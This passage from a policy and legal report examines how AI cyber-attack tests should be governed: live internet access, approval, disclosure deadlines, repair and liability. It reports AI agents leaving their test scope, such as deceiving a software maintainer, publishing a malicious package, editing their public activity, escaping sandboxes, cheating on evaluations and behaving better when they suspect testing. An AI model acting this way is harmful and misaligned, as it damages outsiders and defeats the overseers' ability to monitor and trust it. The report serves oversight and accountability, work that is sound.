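Slow reports are a bigger worry. Annex 13 sets a 12-month target for final air accident reports, but many take longer. By then, the findings might describe models that nobody still tests. Air accident investigators limit this problem by sending out preliminary facts after about 30 days and urgent recommendations as soon as they are ready. An AI investigator could do the same. In AISI's case, it could have recommended in August that every institute and company close open internet connections.

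Investigators would also see working attack code, passwords and evidence of what unreleased models can do, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The commissioner who oversees GCHQ manages a comparable risk with a small, vetted staff. AISI and Anthropic have already restricted access to the full July transcripts in a similar way. The law could let AISI request redactions but leave the decision to the investigator, with an appeal to a judge.

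The remaining objection is that developers might stop giving AISI access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* suggests a partial answer, since a statutory power to obtain models would make access depend less on goodwill. That power would also strengthen the case for oversight, because AISI would be exercising legal power over private companies. But the committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British power to demand an unreleased model might be hard to enforce against a company that keeps it in California.

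Developers do not always refuse outside scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, let METR's reviewers onto its premises after a serious incident. But OpenAI had agreed to that review, whereas a legal investigator could demand material the developer would prefer to keep private. Parliament could reduce the risk of refusal by limiting compulsory investigations to cases in which an agent reached, or nearly reached, someone outside the test. Ordinary results would stay between AISI and the developer, and a company whose models stayed inside the test range would have little to fear from the investigator.

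## Whether attack tests need the live internet, and who should approve it

An agent with no route to the internet will rarely reach anyone outside the test range. Under self-governance, the institute decides whether to connect the agent, while rules of engagement or a law would restrict that choice. If offline tests measure attack ability well enough, an institute can remove most of the risk to outsiders in advance by keeping the agent offline. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much risk outsiders should bear for a better measurement.

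### What an open connection adds

AISI tests models under conditions it has described as "deliberately permissive", because it wants to know how much a misuser could do with a model. Real attackers download tools, read manuals and look up newly published flaws. An agent that cannot do these things has to write its own tools or work without them, so a low score might reflect a lack of software rather than skill.

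A government that trusted an underestimate might tell hospitals and power companies they had more time to prepare than they really did. An overestimate wastes money, but at least the money goes on defences that will probably be useful later.

However, much of a test's realism does not depend on the internet. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that ordinary hacking puzzles are too simple and rarely include defenders watching for an attack. AISI therefore built ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, all of which can run on a sealed network.

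Simulated networks can still produce results that governments act on. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened without planting a route for an attacker. The NCSC's warning about outdated risk analyses followed in December. By then, according to Anthropic, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

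No institute appears to have published a comparison of the same agents on the same range with and without internet access. The claim that offline scores are too low is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the error is.

### How the internet can distort a score

Live access can also make scores too high. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. The researchers used an AI monitor to read each run and label any attempt to cheat. They checked the monitor against examples that people had found, but it could still miss some attempts, so its counts are minimums.

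Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, but they also attacked their host machine and probed the scoring software, which they could do offline. The cheating rates therefore do not measure the effect of internet access alone, and a sealed sandbox would prevent only some of the cheating.

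The table also counts attempts, most of which may have failed. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had turned a failure into an apparent success, its success rate would have been about 14 percentage points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Those scores are probably sound, but the review takes time and may get harder as models improve. Asking the agent can't replace this review, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

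Under its earlier name, the American centre CAISI searched its old transcripts and found agents that had cheated successfully by looking up walkthroughs and answers to hacking challenges on the internet. This should be less of a problem on a private range that an institute has built itself, because nobody will have posted a solution.

Live internet access can also lower an agent's test score. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent in the worst July run kept attacking the outside project until it had used up its token allowance. AISI learned a lot about the agent's conduct from that run, but little about its skill on the range.

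AISI's post on cheating also described a cyber test in which a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, and AISI strengthened its security afterwards. AISI published this account on 21 July, four days before agents in another test began acting against strangers. The earlier agent had attacked the tester, so the danger to outsiders was less obvious, but anyone reviewing the open connection that week should have considered the case.

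### Why Mythos 5 attacked, and whether newer models are safer

Live internet access would be easier to justify if agents reliably stayed within their limits. The October studies by AISI and Anthropic examined why Mythos 5 had not done so.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it continue with its task. They asked models whether the project's maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on the project containing a file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing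 tasks too strongly, but they lacked enough information about the training to test this.

Anthropic had reached a similar view in September about four incidents in its own cyber tests, all of which had internet access by mistake. It called the problem "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the AISI case about as serious, although the agent in that case had tried permitted methods first.

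Both organisations found that later Anthropic models behaved better, but they measured very different improvements. AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, while Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in a simulated challenge with no permitted solution.

| Model | AISI's scenarios | Anthropic's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
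| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

Some of the difference must come from the design, since an agent with no permitted solution has more reason to leave the scope. But a tester can create an impossible task by accident, as AISI did at least twice, so the higher figures are relevant to real tests.

The two organisations also disagree about why the results improved. Anthropic suggests that better training is the cause. In September it reported that adding more alignment exercises, which train a model to respect its limits, had reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI points out that the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave worse when it thinks it is doing ordinary work.

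AISI says its data cannot separate the two causes, so training may have helped. Anthropic's result is some evidence that it did, though it concerns how models reason, not what they do on a live network. Training probably explains part of the improvement, but neither study shows how much.

Progress has also varied across developers. In AISI's scenarios, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra's output described the results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it is unclear whether the model would have acted more carefully on a network it treated as real.

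A low attack rate in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to open a connection.

### Between a sealed range and the open internet

Most of what an agent legitimately needs from the internet is files, and testers can supply those without letting it contact anyone.

The simplest design is a list of permitted sites, with a filter that allows only downloads. PyPI would need the filter as much as GitHub does, because it also accepts uploads from the public.

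**Copies of public sites** can replace the live connection. The institute puts software packages, manuals and databases of known flaws on a server inside the sandbox, and the agent installs what it needs from there. Every run then has the same material, which makes results easier to compare, and staff can remove published solutions beforehand. However, the copies go out of date, and someone has to predict what agents will need. AISI could start with its own logs of what earlier agents downloaded. If an agent requests something unusual, a staff member could check the file and add it by hand.

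Interactive sites are harder to copy. In AISI's October study, an AI model generated realistic responses to the agent's actions, so the agent could appear to submit code to a public project without reaching one. This method is useful for studying how agents behave but less suitable for measuring their skill, because a simulated server might accept an attack that a real one would block.

If institutes often use realistic copies of the internet, agents will have more reason to mistake the real internet for a copy. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. The copies have to stay sealed off so that an agent that makes this mistake still cannot reach anyone.

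An institute could approve access in stages. Agents would first attempt the range without an internet connection. If they failed, testers would check the logs to see whether it was because a tool was missing, add that tool to the local copy and try again. Testers could ask for live downloads only if the agents needed something specific that the local copy could not provide.

### Who should say yes

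The test team is best placed to judge whether an agent failed because it lacked a tool, but it needs the logs and a working solution to the task to do so. Because the team wants the result and would not suffer the harm that live internet access could cause, it should not approve that access alone.

An **internal board** could include security staff and exclude anyone working on the test. It would need to know why a local copy was inadequate, how the filter had performed when people tried to bypass it, how the model had behaved in the harshest available simulation, and who could stop the run. It would also need a complete list of connected tests, which can be hard to compile. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought agents might have had internet access. It later found that it had missed a set of connected tests, which contained its fourth incident.

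A minister can answer to Parliament for exposing the public to a risk, even without being able to judge a network filter. British law already gives ministers a similar task. Before an intelligence agency hacks a suspect's device, it normally needs a warrant from a secretary of state, approved by a current or former senior judge. They consider whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would work. A minister deciding on a live agent test should ask the same questions, and would need a plain account of who might be harmed and how badly. The minister responsible for AISI also wants its tests to succeed, which is a reason to require a second, independent approval, as the warrant system does.

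An outside body could provide that signature if it had the board's evidence and enough technical knowledge to challenge it. Research ethics boards offer a model. Under American federal rules, an ethics board can waive participants' consent only if the risk to them is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. A test of an offensive agent on the open internet would have trouble meeting the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on the comparison that nobody has published.

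For now, the model's developer is the closest thing AISI has to an outside approver. Anthropic requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But a developer has no more right than an institute to accept a risk on a stranger's behalf.

The level of approval could depend on who is exposed:

| Access | Who bears the risk | Approver |
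|---|---|---|
| None, or local copies only | Mainly the institute | Test team |
| Downloads from listed live sites | Outsiders, if the filter fails | Internal board |
| Interaction with a live service whose owner consents | The owner and its users | Board and outside body |
| Open internet | Anyone | Minister and outside body, and only after evidence that nothing safer would do |

### A test of the need for live access

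An institute could gather that evidence by running the same models on the same range under three conditions: sealed, with local copies, and with filtered live downloads. It would have to remove published solutions from the copies and discount any run in which an agent found an answer online.

AISI's published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are based on ten attempts per model, which would be too few to show whether live downloads help agents complete attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completed attacks from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the institute would need about 97 runs with live downloads and as many without. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 of each. The institute would probably need fewer runs if it counted completed steps as well as completed attacks.

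If local copies produced about the same scores as live downloads, institutes would have no good reason to connect agents to the internet when measuring ability. If live downloads produced higher scores, testers could use the logs to find which files had helped and add them to the copies. Institutes would have a case for live access only if a substantial gap remained after that.

AISI could start with less work by studying the transcripts it already holds, since many of its past cyber tests had an open internet connection. Sorting the agents' requests into tools, manuals, solutions and contact with outsiders would show how often successful attacks on a range depended on something only the live internet could provide.

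Institutes would need to repeat the comparison as models improve, because a stronger agent may be able to write a tool that a weaker one had to download. If so, internet access will add less to scores over time, while the agents using it become more dangerous.

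## How soon affected people and the public must be told

An agent may reach someone outside the test even when an institute approves internet access carefully, and the institute must then decide whom to tell and how quickly. The deadlines for disclosing software flaws are a poor guide because they give a maker weeks to write a fix before the public learns of the flaw. Someone an agent has attacked may need to delete a file or change a password the same day.

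### Four audiences

The affected party should be told first, because it can protect itself with little information. A maintainer who learns that a proposed change came from a test agent can reject it without knowing why the agent wrote it. A limit of 24 hours from the first credible suspicion would be realistic. The first message needs to give only the times of contact, the accounts and addresses the agent used, anything it left behind, and someone to call.

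A warning must also reach a person. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI emailed a warning at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency responsible, Services Australia, checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. An institute should telephone as well as write, and keep trying until someone acknowledges the warning.

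The institute should contact the platform its agent used as soon as it has stopped the agent, ideally within the hour. The platform can suspend accounts, delete malicious files and contact users whose details the institute does not have. OpenAI (2026) committed to notifying the owners of other services directly after finding that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on those services. A platform also holds evidence that the agent cannot alter. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier public activity, so a project's visible history may be unreliable. GitHub's internal logs would be better evidence, provided someone asks GitHub to keep them.

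A cyber authority such as the NCSC can check whether other organisations have seen the same activity and can alert its counterpart in another country. A data protection regulator protects people whose personal data the agent took. Both are used to receiving a short early warning and then a fuller report, so limits of 24 hours for the warning and 72 hours for the report would suit them.

The public can wait longest, perhaps a week, but only public notice can alert other testers and reach affected parties whom nobody has identified. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it, and a tester may have no way to find all their owners.

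### What the law already requires

Existing law sets firm deadlines for telling authorities and vaguer ones for telling victims.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it bind an institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | An organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours to the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely. "Without undue delay" to people at high risk | Yes, including AISI, with an exemption for national security |
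| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The same | The same | Yes, if the institute is in a member state |
| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | A covered organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report within a month of that notice | Possibly, if it belongs to a member state's central government. Not AISI |
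| US federal incident guidelines | An agency's security team identifies a possible compromise of a federal system | One hour to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Yes, including NIST's centre |
| US Federal Information Security Modernization Act | An agency has reason to conclude that a major incident has occurred | Seven days to Congress | Yes, including NIST's centre |

These rules are poorly suited to tests of offensive agents. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. AISI's agents mostly deceived people and planted code, and AISI does not report in its post that they took personal data from anyone's system, so the 72-hour deadline may never have applied. If it did, it expired on the morning of 31 July, four days before AISI published its report.

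If an agent takes personal data, the organisation that held the data must report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In one test that Irregular built for Anthropic, agents got into a real company's database and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. The company had not noticed, so if British or European law covered it, its 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic got in touch. When a tester delays telling the affected company, the company's customers also find out later.

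The American one-hour rule is the fastest, but it applies to compromised federal systems. In a case like AISI's, the government's computers work normally while an agent uses them to attack someone else. NIS2 fits such a case better, because an incident can count as significant if it could do considerable damage to other people or organisations. But it exempts public bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement, and some institutes might claim that exemption. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would not cover AISI either.

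At least one proposed law would explicitly exempt tests from its reporting requirement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to report a short list of events, including loss of control, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This would exempt most of the incidents that became public in 2026.

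### How long the 2026 warnings took

The dates below come mainly from the testers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three of the company's four cases, all in environments built by Irregular. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* is the source for the OpenAI test at Irregular. For the intrusion at Hugging Face, the first date comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and the rest from OpenAI. Figures in brackets are the number of days since the previous known date.

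| Incident | First known act | Tester detected it | Tester told those affected | Public notice | Act to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | 25 July | 28 July (3) | Unknown. GitHub heard before 4 August | 4 August (7) | 10 days |
| Anthropic and Irregular, first three cases | April, day unknown | 24 July (85 to 114) | 27 July (3), except one organisation that Anthropic had not reached by 30 July | 30 July (3) | 91 to 120 days |
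| Anthropic and Irregular, fourth case | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | September | 7 to 9 months |
| OpenAI and Irregular | 29 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August (6) | 6 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 July | 19 July (10) | 20 July (1) | 21 July (1) | 12 days |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (29) | 24 September (14) | 97 days |

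The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the warning because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June. The dates in the table are 83 days apart.

In all three rows that give both figures, the tester took longer to notice the incident than it then took to warn the affected party. The victims did not always notice sooner. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious on its own side. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that someone had alerted the FBI by then.

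CyberScoop dates the OpenAI test to 29 July, which is troubling if correct. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July that its test environments had unintended internet access, and an OpenAI model using the same environment would have attacked a real website two days later. But 29 July could also be the day Irregular reported an older incident to OpenAI, and neither company's published dates settle the question.

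The table includes only incidents that a tester found and chose to disclose, or that a government made public. Undetected incidents would have longer delays, so these figures probably understate the typical delay.

### Reasons to wait

Investigators sometimes delay a warning so that an intruder inside a network does not change tactics or destroy evidence. This reason hardly applies to an institute, which can switch off its own agent, as AISI did. An institute has a better reason to delay publication while malicious files and working passwords are still online, because readers could use them, as they could have used the credential that one of AISI's agents exposed on GitHub. Warning GitHub privately gets such material removed sooner.

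A more serious reason for delay is the need to verify the facts. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI waited to warn Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and the company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response.

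Anthropic, by contrast, published six days after finding its first three incidents, and in September it said that its desire to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. The search had missed a set of transcripts. The company had also said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and it now thought it should not have made such a strong claim based on the models' own statements.

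Anthropic corrected the number of incidents and its explanation for them. It did not withdraw its account of what the agents had done to the three organisations, so those organisations lost nothing by being told early. But people trying to learn from the report had a misleading explanation for about a month. An institute can avoid this by using the first notice to describe what the agent did and a later one to explain why.

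Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of such a notice. The company published it on 16 July, no more than a few days after detecting the intrusion. It explained how the intruder got in and what it reached, advised users to replace their access tokens, and admitted that it did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI also handled notification well. On 20 July, before it had worked out that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, it asked Hugging Face to replace some exposed credentials.

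A hasty warning may be wrong, which would waste a volunteer's time and make the next warning less credible. But the recipient can check it too. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw OpenAI had reported, and started strengthening its systems before it had finished checking.

The risk of imitation is a reason to edit the public account. A full description of how an agent deceived a maintainer or left a sandbox could help criminals, and future models might learn from it. OpenAI dealt with this risk by releasing details in stages. On 21 July it wrote that its agents had escaped through an unpatched flaw in software for installing packages, and a week later it named the product, Artifactory. The affected party usually needs more detail than the public and can receive it privately on the first day.

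An institute also has reason to edit a report to protect a victim's identity. SC Media (2026) notes that AISI named neither Demir nor the project in its August report, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations in them. But leaving out a name takes almost no time, and it may not keep the person anonymous for long. Demir argued with the agent on a public website, and Reuters later identified him. An institute should tell people like Demir when it plans to publish, show them what it will say about them, and ask whether they want credit.

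Some victims may want a delay. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A victim that is still closing a security hole should be able to ask for a few more days, but it should not be able to veto the announcement, because other people may be at risk from the same agent.

The order of events in July is the best evidence for publishing quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, while it was still investigating. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its transcripts on 23 July, and it found its first three incidents on 24 July. OpenAI's review of its older runs, which uncovered the Medicare breach, also followed the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had waited for a complete account before publishing, as it did before warning Australia, the organisations that Anthropic's models had attacked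 would probably have been told later.

A tester that delays can also lose the goodwill it needs. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". An institute that needs cooperation from foreign governments and software maintainers would have trouble recovering from a similar complaint.

### When the clock should start

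Most legal deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. Under a 24-hour deadline of that kind, AISI could have waited until 29 July to warn people, four days after the first unsanctioned action. Under a 72-hour deadline, it could have waited until 31 July, six days after that action.

A 72-hour limit from discovery would also have made little difference to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI met it in the first three Irregular cases and at Hugging Face, apart from the organisation Anthropic could not reach. The limit would have cut the Medicare delay only from 83 days to about 57, because most of that delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach.

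An awareness rule also leaves room to argue about who has to be aware. OpenAI describes several early signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal server. The company fixed what it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the public internet again the next day.

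The June and July alerts came before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so they could not have started a deadline for reporting it, but OpenAI should have stopped the tests in response to them. A reporting deadline could have started in May, when agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. If a deadline started only when senior staff understood what junior staff had seen, an organization with poor internal communication would get more time to report.

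An institute's notification period should start when any employee or automated alert gives reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent has reached an outsider. American health privacy rules go further and treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a test like that, AISI could not have used its lack of purpose-built monitoring to postpone the deadline.

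The strictest option is to count the time limit from the agent's first act. A 24-hour limit would then have expired on 26 July, two days before AISI's alert. Punishing an institute just for missing that deadline would be unfair, because it cannot give notice of something it does not know about, but it can control how often it checks. If it had to scan every connected run at least every 12 hours and warn affected parties within 24 hours of a credible suspicion, those parties would hear within 36 hours of the act, provided the scan detected it.

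Scans will sometimes fail, so the law could also require the institute to explain to an outside reviewer what its monitoring had missed whenever a warning went out more than seven days after the act. Every incident in the table with a known date of notice would have required such an explanation.

### Searching old logs

If the deadline for warning affected parties starts when an attack happens, institutes have a reason not to audit old transcripts, because the warning for any attack they find from last year would already be months late. The rule should therefore count a warning about an incident found in an audit as on time if the institute sends it within 24 hours of the discovery. Penalties should be for skipping the audit or hiding its results.

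Audits need this protection because they have uncovered serious cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that Information Age describes as covering "billions" of test and training runs. Preparing for an outside review helped reveal Anthropic's fourth incident, an attack that had gone unreported since January. It came to light in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, including many from work unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

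The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). An institute could test its search better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Some should include an agent's false claim that its target is simulated, since such claims can mislead a monitor.

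In August, AISI gave no date for finishing the audit of its past evaluations. A legal duty could set a deadline and require a new search whenever another tester discloses a new kind of failure. It would also have to stop institutes from deleting the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check which records would still exist after 90 days. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found the January incident in August, and it might also have missed the April one.

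## Who repairs the harm and who is liable

A warning lets the affected party limit the damage, but someone still has to undo what the agent did and pay for the time and money lost. After July, AISI helped GitHub clean up and contacted other affected parties, but apparently no law required it to do most of this.

### What repair involves

Repair begins with stopping the agent, but ending its run may not be enough. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol used accounts with outside internet providers to put attack tools online, and such tools can keep running after the sandbox shuts down. Staff therefore need a list of everything the agent started outside the sandbox.

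They must then preserve the evidence before deleting anything. The institute can save a copy of the agent's virtual machine and ask the platform and the model's developer to keep their own records. The developer's records may be better than the institute's. According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI received only summaries of the models' reasoning, which AISI cautioned might be less faithful than the original. On 4 August, a group of American attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). An institute should preserve its evidence without waiting for such a request.

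Deleting the agent's accounts and code can take several attempts, because other people may have copied a public project, and package libraries are often mirrored on other servers. The institute can revoke its agent's own credentials, but only the owners of stolen passwords and keys can replace them. Those owners may also need an engineer's help to rebuild a system from a clean backup.

Some effects appear later. Malicious code often contacts a server for instructions, so the institute should keep control of any address its agent used for that purpose and watch for incoming connections. A connection three months later would reveal a copy that everyone had missed. The institute's last duty is to compensate people for harm it cannot undo, including the time they lost.

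### Whether the testers committed a crime

The main British law against hacking is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data, or that recklessly risk doing so. Section 3ZA covers acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to health services, and carries a life sentence in the most serious cases.

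An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need a human defendant. Sections 3 and 3ZA treat "causing an act to be done" as doing it, which could make a tester responsible for what an agent does. The obstacle is that the defendant must actually know the act is unauthorised, although recklessness about the damage can be enough. AISI's staff opened the connection so that agents could download tools. On the published facts, they were at worst careless about what else the agents might do.

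Testers could gain that knowledge during a run. If they saw an agent attacking a stranger and let it continue, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case. A repair could also be legally riskier than the original test, because an employee who logs in to a stranger's server without the owner's consent to delete the agent's files knows that the access is unauthorised. The institute should therefore leave the repair to the owner or the platform, or get permission first.

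The Act applies even if the target was abroad, as long as the defendant was in the relevant part of the UK at the time. Whether it applies to the Crown is less clear. No section expressly binds the Crown, so under the rule the UK Supreme Court applied in the prison smoking case, the Act would do so only if Parliament had clearly implied it. 6KBW, a barristers' chambers, describes the rule as covering ministers and Crown servants too. But according to Law Gazette's report of the case, this is a rule for interpreting statutes and not, strictly, an immunity from liability.

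There is a good argument that Parliament meant to include Crown servants. Section 13 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the intelligence agencies to obtain a warrant for certain hacking that would otherwise be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. That requirement makes little sense if the agencies' staff could not commit the offence. No court appears to have decided the point.

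Health and safety law offers a compromise by binding the Crown without allowing Crown bodies to be prosecuted for breaking it. HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies* describes the formal censure used instead when the evidence would otherwise have justified prosecution. Individual Crown employees can still be prosecuted, according to HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees*. In 2003, Lord Filkin, a minister, defended the Crown's general immunity by arguing that criminal liability could make government too cautious and divert public money into litigation (Hansard, *HL Deb 01 July 2003 vol 650 cc97-8WA*). A censure avoids both problems but does not compensate the victim.

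### Suing the British government

A civil claim is more likely to succeed. Under section 2 of the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*, the Crown is liable for torts (civil wrongs) committed by its "servants or agents", much as a private employer would be. "Agent" in this Act includes an independent contractor but not software. The claimant must therefore show that a human being, such as the official who approved the internet connection, would have been personally liable.

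The claimant would normally sue the department. The Cabinet Office's *List of Authorised Government Departments 2026* (2026) includes the Cabinet Office, which had taken over AISI three days before the first unsanctioned action. A claimant who is unsure which department to sue can sue the Attorney General.

The most likely claim is negligence, and *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a close parallel. In that case, young offenders left their island camp at night, allegedly while the officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. AISI's testers were in a similar position because they controlled an agent that was likely to cause trouble for outsiders if nobody watched it.

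A claimant need not show that the defendant foresaw exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The Crown was still liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. By the same reasoning, harm caused by an AISI agent might count as foreseeable if AISI could have foreseen that an agent told to attack something might attack the wrong target, even if AISI did not expect the agent to deceive anyone.

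The type of loss is a harder problem, because English law generally does not compensate a stranger for negligence that causes only a loss of money or time. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit it lost while the power was off. A maintainer whose computer was damaged could claim for the damage, but one who spent a week checking code would have to argue that malicious code in a hosted project is damage to property. No court appears to have decided whether it is.

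A lawsuit could at least produce evidence. Under section 28 of the 1947 Act, a court can order the Crown to hand over documents and answer written questions, unless disclosure would harm the public interest. But section 21 prevents the court from granting an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim, so it could declare the claimant's rights but not order AISI to remove an agent's code.

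People may also have a separate claim under data protection law. Article 82 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation, and the Data Protection Act 2018 binds the Crown. Once a claimant proves a breach and the resulting damage, the organisation is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. This could help someone whose personal data an agent stole. It could also help the maintainers whose identities the agent researched in July, if that research was unlawful processing by AISI.

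The claimant still has to prove damage. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court refused compensation for the mere loss of control over personal data, though it was applying an older Act. Time spent checking code would count as damage only if the misuse of personal data had caused it. No court appears to have decided whether an institute is responsible under this law for data that its agent collects outside a test.

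### Suing the American government

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, also depends on intent, since several of its offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread between computers much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, whether or not he intended the damage. An institute that meant its agent to attack only a test range would not have intended even the access. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's choice of target can count as its operator's intent.

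The CFAA also allows victims to sue, usually only if losses reach $5,000 within a year. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a criminal case, an appeals court counted the time salaried staff spent on repairs as part of the loss. It is unclear whether a volunteer's unpaid time counts. Suing a federal institute is harder still, because the CFAA does not clearly waive the government's immunity from lawsuits.

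In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the United States consented to be sued for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law. The victim must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and can sue once the agency denies the claim or six months pass without a decision. The Act does not cover negligence by contractors, so the government could avoid liability if an outside firm ran the test and no federal employee was at fault.

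The most important limit is the exception for discretionary functions, which protects decisions that involve judgment about public policy. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether that choice was of a kind that could involve policy. In *Berkovitz*, a baby caught polio from a vaccine. The family could sue over the allegation that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

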